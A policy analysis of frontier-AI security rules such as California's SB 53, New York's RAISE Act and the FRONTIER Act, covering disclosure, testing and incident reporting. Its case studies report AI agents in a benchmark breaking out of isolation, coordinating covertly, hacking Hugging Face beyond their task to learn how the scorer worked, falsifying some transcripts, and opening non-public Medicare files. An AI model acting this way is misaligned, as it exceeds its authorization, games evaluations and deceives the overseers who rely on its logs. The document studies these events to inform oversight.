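# Policy options for AI security risks: transparency, testing, secure design and liability

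## The security risks at issue and the rules proposed against them

Alongside laws on privacy, fair hiring and child protection in artificial intelligence, a smaller group of laws and bills addresses security risks: that an AI system helps someone break into computers or make a weapon, that a thief copies the system, or that the system does damage nobody asked it to do. Officials in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have proposed four kinds of rule, which would require companies to disclose what they know about their systems, let outsiders test them, build and guard them securely, or pay for any harm the systems cause. As of December 2026, some of these rules are law in US states and the European Union, while the main US federal proposals are still bills, drafts and outlines.

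Most of the rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers want a measurable threshold, and several use the amount of computing that went into training. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and counts later substantial modifications towards the total, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer is the company that trains the model, as distinct from a business that builds a product on it or a person who uses it. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for instance by running code or opening web pages, as well as answering questions.

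### Four kinds of risk

The most familiar danger is that people use AI to attack others. In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. Only four months earlier, some fifty experts at a Washington roundtable had broadly agreed that attackers were using AI for little more than improving old methods such as phishing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026).

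Thieves may also want the model itself. The roundtable's participants thought that many frontier companies guarded their weights about as well as a university laboratory or a start-up, and they treated theft as a strategic risk for governments as well as a loss for the company. They were discussing what might happen, but a milder case, a leak, has already occurred. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

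Agents can exceed their authorization with no human attacker involved. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case.

Finally, attackers exploit flaws in AI products and platforms, as they do in any other software. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes how someone with no tie to OpenAI published a repository under the company's name on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The repository reached the site's trending list before anyone found the malware in it.

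### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two reports published on 26 August 2026 contain most of what the public knows about the July break-in: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

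OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The company wanted to learn what its models could do so that it could choose safeguards for them, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. It did not intend them to have internet access. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol itself played a smaller part. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible as set.

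The first sign came two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents during training on an internal server that supplied software packages. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet through the same server. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, agent traffic took the server down, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not grasp how far the agents were communicating. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed one route and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company's technical report as a record of warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

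By 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 9 July one of them took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and on 10 July another found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and spread through several of its server clusters on 12 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the intruder out and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after agents had turned back towards the company's internal networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced it on 21 July.

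METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but continued anyway, while some refused to take part.

OpenAI's report states that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a narrower account, as expected of a notice written within days. It lists a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, reports no tampering with public models or datasets, and does not establish whether the intruder accessed customer data. Hugging Face also reported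 the incident to law enforcement. Neither company's account gives a monetary estimate of the damage.

The reports emphasize different motives. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online, and Fortune (2026) likewise described agents looking for test answers. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They could already produce the hidden strings, but they had read that the scorer would also check their method. In OpenAI's version, the scorer did not check the method, so the attack gained them nothing. METR also found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, which matters for any rule that relies on a model's logs as evidence.

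METR's inquiry had limits. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used AI tools, which they call often unreliable, for much of the reading. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the account of May, and of the last week inside OpenAI's own networks, comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI is also the only source for the estimate, made with hindsight, that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It did not run that monitoring on these tests.

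### How the rules differ

Rules against these dangers differ in when they act, in who judges the developer, and in what the developer owes.

A transparency mandate works mostly before harm occurs. It requires developers to provide a written safety plan, a report on each new model, and prompt notice to government when something has gone wrong. Officials and the public can evaluate this information, but a pure disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to approve the model.

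A testing mandate requires developers to let outsiders examine a model and judge it independently before it can do harm. These outsiders may be officials, such as those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, or private evaluators. Bills differ on what should follow from a bad result. The American AI Security Act, which MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

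Secure-by-design duties also apply before harm occurs, but they require the developer to meet a standard of care in building its products and protecting its model weights and test systems. A regulator or standards body decides what counts as adequate. Liability applies after harm occurs, when a court decides whether the developer owes money to those it has harmed. It can also prevent harm indirectly, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care.

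Bills mix these kinds of rule. The FRONTIER Act combines safety plans, incident reports and outside verifiers with an emergency power to suspend a model. A few proposals go beyond all four. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and banning superintelligence outright, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

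The phrase "before harm" also does not specify whether a duty begins with training, with use inside the company, or with release to the public. In the Hugging Face case, a check required only before release would not have covered the research model involved, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

### The case for rules and the case for waiting

One premise of the economic argument for regulation is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, yet it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Economists call such a cost an externality, and they usually predict that a company will spend too little on preventing it. Participants in the 2025 roundtable described the same imbalance, in which the firm bears the full cost of better security while the benefits spread to everyone. They added that competition makes voluntary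 promises harder to keep. The premise does not depend on their agreement, which deserves some caution because the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strict AI rules, helped to organize and pay for the event.

The second premise is that developers know more about their models than anyone else does. For five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, neither the victim nor the public knew whose agents had carried out the attack, though by then the first warnings had been inside OpenAI for weeks. Customers, insurers and officials cannot reward careful developers if they cannot tell them from careless ones. Disclosure and testing rules address this shortage of information, while liability and security standards address the externality more directly.

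Opponents reply that existing law already applies. Breaking into computers is a crime, an injured company can sue for negligence, and consumer-protection agencies can pursue firms that mislead the public. This argument is stronger when a person uses AI to commit an ordinary crime than when an agent acts on its own, because computer-crime law depends on what a person intended. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A negligence claim would not require malicious intent, but a court would have to decide, with few precedents, what counts as reasonable care in testing such a model.

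Hasty rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma. Those who favor waiting can add that the damage so far is modest. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts observed that recently disclosed incidents at leading laboratories had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that differing state laws are costly and confusing, and that a federal framework is worth having only if it replaces them.

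The worry about premature rules applies most to detailed technical requirements and least to disclosure. Disclosure rules let developers choose their own safeguards and produce evidence for later rules, which is the rationale Singer and colleagues give for California's law. Legislators seem to have reached a similar view. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what industry already did had become law. Most of these modest laws are too new to show whether they prevent harm.

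### The main proposals and their status

In the United States, state laws are the furthest along. According to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie, California's law is in effect, New York's is about to take effect, and Illinois's audit requirement is due to start in 2028. He also lists a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks. President Donald Trump's administration has preferred voluntary measures, including an accord that six technology chief executives signed in September.

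The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles but no bill. They include an independent audit before any covered model is released, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced another early-stage plan. Outside the United States, the EU AI Act already binds developers. Australia has so far only accepted a review's recommendations, including that officials consider deadlines for reporting incidents that involve agents, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing,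 Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

| Proposal | Sponsor | Key date | Kind of rule | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Transparency, audits and outside verification, emergency orders | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Cantwell framework | Sen. Maria Cantwell (D) | 7 October 2026 | Security standards, testing and audits, transparency | Principles only |
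| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) | 19 November 2026 | Broad AI safety legislation | Outline only |
| Anthropic draft bill | Anthropic | Reported 5 November 2026 | Transparency, testing and outside review, court-ordered halts | Early private draft, shared with members of Congress |
| American AI Security Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D) and Mike Lawler (R) | Introduced 10 November 2026 | Government testing before release | In committee |
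| SB 53 | California | In effect since January 2026 | Transparency | In force |
| RAISE Act | New York | Takes effect January 2027 | Transparency | Enacted |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Audits begin in 2028 | Transparency, audits | Enacted |
| EU AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024 | Transparency, testing, security | Applies in stages; duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
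| Response to AI review | Australian government | November 2026 | Incident reporting under consideration | 18 recommendations accepted; no reporting rule or start date |

The federal bills in the table will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The original would have barred states from imposing their own new duties on the matters it covers.

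Democrats plan to require independent testing of advanced systems, strengthen consumer protection and perhaps clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also describes proposals for federal safety standards, mandatory incident reports and, from some lawmakers, a required "kill switch". AP found no consensus on which ideas will reach a final bill, or on whether federal law should displace state law. Any of these rules will need Republican support to become federal law. Democrats' 56 senators fall short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and neither their House nor their Senate majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto from Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

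## Duties to publish safety plans and model reports

A publication duty requires a developer to make information public, usually on its own website. Under confidential reporting, the developer sends information to a government office, which may keep it secret. Most laws on frontier AI use both. Only officials can act on a confidential plan, whereas journalists, insurers and rivals can also use a published one to check on the developer.

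The first federal duty in the United States was to report confidentially to the government. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report to the Commerce Department on training runs above 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the model weights and what they had found through red-teaming, a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail or do harm. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished its rule for regular reports.

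By the end of 2025, twelve companies had voluntarily published safety frameworks, which are written plans for finding and limiting severe risks. California then made publishing them a legal duty.

### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a policy plan instead. Their report led to SB 53. Analysts at the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and said it relied on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. Newsom signed it in September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

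The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write a framework, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that the framework must cover. The developer has to describe how it:

- draws on national and international standards and industry practice;
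- sets thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests models against them;
- applies safeguards when a model reaches a threshold;
- reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updates the framework, and decides when a changed model needs a new report;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
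- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure through internal governance that staff carry out the plan;
- manages risks from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

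SB 53 lists the topics the framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about each. As the law is worded, a developer that seldom uses outside assessors could satisfy the fifth item by describing that practice. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The second document is a transparency report, due by the time a model is deployed. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Developers may include all this in a system card, the technical document that many already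 publish with a new model.

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, and it excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. Developers therefore don't have to publish a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but these are exempt from the state's public-records law. SB 53 required no public report on the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face case, though OpenAI still had to explain in its framework how it managed risks from such models.

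SB 53 lets developers redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require them to send the full version to the state.

A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not misstate its compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A large developer that breaks these rules, fails to publish a required document or doesn't follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

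### How the New York, federal and European rules differ

New York's RAISE Act, as amended under an agreement between Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature, has publication requirements closely resembling those of SB 53. According to Hochul's December 2025 announcement, the act also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports, and it allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

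The FRONTIER Act would take some discretion away from developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The bill's text, published on Representative Trahan's House website, would also require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact for the public. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons could postpone the public report, as long as the Under Secretary received it on time.

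Unlike SB 53, the bill would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a thirty-day breach could cost up to $30 million. The bill also allows courts to order compliance, which SB 53's penalty section does not mention. But its ban on false statements is narrower. It covers only those that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, while SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

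In the European Union, the detailed documents go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, and signatories must give the office a framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce such risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

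### Why publish at all?

The reasoning behind SB 53 is called "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues explain that government trusts companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. They trace the idea to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had requested from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Some advocates of the approach have a stake in its outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote both reports, now works at Anthropic, and another member of the Carnegie writing group has joined the California office that receives the confidential summaries.

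The argument for publication duties depends on three premises: developers know things about risk that outsiders do not, publication reveals this knowledge, and someone can act on it.

The missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in support the first of these, but they also show that publication rules cannot make a company disclose what it does not know, since OpenAI's leaders lacked a full picture of what some of their staff had seen. Developers are sometimes unsure about their models' abilities too. OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to measure whether a model can work independently over long periods and relies on substitute tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

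Supporters reply that having to report makes companies look for risks. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* argues that yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports give regulators continuous feedback. It also claims that SB 53 turns catastrophic risk into a duty of care that courts can evaluate. That claim goes beyond the statute, which mentions due care only in a statement of the legislature's intent. The duty a court can enforce is to follow the published plan.

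### Do published plans reveal much?

On the evidence so far, the second premise is the weakest of the three. In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and four colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, graded all twelve published frameworks. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, uses 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other established fields. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Each company received a score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, with supporting quotations and reasons.

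Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on plans to look for previously unknown risks. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable test. For major steps such as a pause in development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider", which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the company kept its word.

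The scores are low partly because the companies were measured against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks may be natural in a young field. They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from measures that at least one competitor had already promised. The study graded written commitments rather than conduct, so a company could behave better or worse than its plan. Stelling and colleagues also note that scoring involves judgement.

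Even precise plans can be hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks differ in how they define risk levels, how often they require tests, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a danger threshold. They also differ in their most drastic measures. Some companies are prepared to delete model weights, while others would only pause development.

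SaferAI graded plans that companies wrote before SB 53 took effect, so its grades provide a baseline for the law. Grading the same companies again would show whether the legal duty improved their plans. The duty could also make plans worse, because a company that faces a fine for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less or to word the promise loosely. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California must make in implementing the law. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would address vagueness directly, but the officials who wrote them would need to know which details matter.

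Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship. It rated the statute on a four-level scale and found only partial or vague alignment. This rating is weak evidence of whether the disclosures are useful, because a law that regulates only disclosure will score poorly against a broad list of regulatory goals.

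Redaction also removes information. Under SB 53, a reader can see that a passage is missing and usually why, but cannot judge whether the reason is sound. The Attorney General could demand the full text in an investigation, which is one reason developers must keep it for five years. Under the FRONTIER Act and the EU Code, officials receive the full documents automatically, but the public still does not.

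### Who acts on what companies publish?

A dispute in February 2026 was an early test of the third premise. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the framework with the model's safety report and alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards against deception and sabotage by a model rated "high", and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

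OpenAI denied any breach, saying the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it had used the safety report to explain what it meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported.

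Publication worked up to a point in this dispute. The Midas Project, an outside group with no special access, found a possible breach within days because both documents were public. But it had no power to settle the matter, which would require deciding what the framework meant and whether OpenAI's tests of autonomy were good enough. Stelling and colleagues had already observed that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

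SB 53 can help the state learn about problems from company employees. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections do not require anyone to report, but they could matter more than the published reports in a case like Hugging Face, where the important facts were in internal records.

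The state's main enforcement effort so far concerns the same break-in. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, and his announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

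The suit relies on older law. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and mentions none under SB 53. Bonta seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum. He also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not provide. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

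Two of those allegations concern disclosure. The state calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, which suggests that a company's public statements can give an Attorney General grounds for enforcement even without a special AI law. It also says that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 does not require companies to publish such a count. If the allegation is right, ten months of mandatory publication had left a large gap in disclosure, and direct questions from an investigator would be a better way to fill it.

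### Attackers, free speech and changes of plan

Some opponents worry that a report explaining which attacks a model can carry out, or how the company detects misuse, may help people who want to misuse the model. SB 53 addresses this with its redaction rule and by requiring only summaries of risk assessments. METR's report on the break-in offers some evidence that this compromise can work, since METR judged that OpenAI's redactions had removed little of importance to its conclusions. However, METR had seen the original material, which ordinary readers of a redacted framework do not see.

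The main constitutional objection to these duties in the United States is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient standard and allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. Courts often review other compelled statements much more strictly. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two of the state's disclosure laws early in the litigation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* it held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* it reached the same conclusion about a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content, although those assessments went to the state and not to the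 public.

A developer could argue that a catastrophic-risk assessment is likewise a contested opinion, and *NetChoice* suggests that keeping the assessment confidential would not fully resolve the objection. Defenders can reply that both rulings concerned judgements about lawful expression, whereas SB 53 deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 also lets each company choose its own thresholds and describe its own conduct, much as securities law makes listed companies describe their business risks. This reply is convincing for facts such as a release date or the use of outside evaluators, but less so for a company's opinion of how dangerous its model is. If a court struck down the requirement to give that opinion, SB 53's severability clause would allow the rest of the law to stand.

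The last objection is that a company can rewrite the plan it has to follow. Anthropic had promised to pause development of models for which it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Two months earlier, SaferAI had given Anthropic the best score of the twelve companies. It had also warned that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards can fall across the industry.

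SB 53 permits such a change if the company publishes the new framework and a justification. Even this rule may not have applied, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore put its most demanding promises in a document that the law does not enforce.

It makes sense to let companies revise their plans, because tests improve, new dangers appear, and a company that could never withdraw a promise would make few of them. A published justification lets outsiders judge whether the company has learned something or merely lowered its standards, which Stelling and colleagues found hard to tell from earlier revisions. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to accept the justification before the change takes effect. The FRONTIER Act's federal minimum would limit how far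 a company could weaken its plan, though the amount of protection would depend on where the Under Secretary set that minimum.

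## Duties to report incidents to government

Incident reporting duties cover what has gone wrong, whereas publication duties cover a developer's plans and the models it releases. Incident reports usually go to a government office in confidence. Each law or bill has to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it, and specify when the reporting period begins.

### What counts as an incident

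The narrowest definitions are those already enacted in the United States. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any of four events is a "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
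- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A thief could copy the weights of a leading model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. The requirement that someone be hurt also weakens the law's emergency rule, which gives a developer 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control that has not yet injured anyone usually doesn't count as a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour duty may not apply while there is still time to prevent the injury.

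New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026), but has a shorter deadline. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, and that the bill allows 72 hours for reporting, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. The bill's text, on Representative Trahan's House website, does not define "loss of control".

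The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, goes further. It would cover a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators or gain unauthorized access, whether or not they succeed. It would also cover near misses in which luck rather than the developer's safeguards prevented serious harm, and the discovery of certain dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department would decide which models are covered.

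The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines according to the type of harm and asks for updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident.

Anthropic's draft bill would have developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The summaries by Business Today and Baker Botts give no deadline for developers, and the 72-hour limit they mention applies to outside evaluators who find an imminent risk. The draft is based on a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, which called for disclosing incidents on an ongoing basis. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's 19-Page AI Framework*, the framework would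 allow 15 days to report a model that subverts its own controls.

| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Weight theft or loss of control causing death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | $1 million per violation |
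| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Weight theft or loss of control, even without injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours from discovery if lives are at imminent risk | Commerce Department; law enforcement in the 24-hour case | $1 million per violation per day |
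| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill) | Attempted evasion, deception or unauthorized access; credible weight theft; dangerous capabilities; near misses | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days, sooner for imminent or ongoing risk | Commerce Department | $2 million per violation per day |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
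| Anthropic draft bill | Critical safety incidents | Not given in the summaries | Not given for developers; 15 days in the June framework | Commerce Department | Not given in the summaries |

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalty applies only to large ones.

### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal connected with Medicare, the public health-insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that Australian officials have cited the episode as evidence that voluntary arrangements are not enough.

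The table below applies each rule as if it had been in force and had covered the model. The third column shows the earliest and latest due dates, which assume OpenAI learned of the access on the first or last day of August. The fourth shows when the report would have been due if the same deadline had run from the event.

| Rule | Would the event have counted? | Due date, counted from discovery | Due date, counted from the event |
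|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not: no injury, and no sign of catastrophic risk | 16 August to 15 September | 3 July |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reason | 4 August to 3 September | 21 June |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, if the agent's conduct amounts to loss of control | 4 August to 3 September | 21 June |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, unless a test designed to provoke such behaviour was the only cause | 8 August to 7 September | 25 June |
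| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August to 5 September | 23 June |
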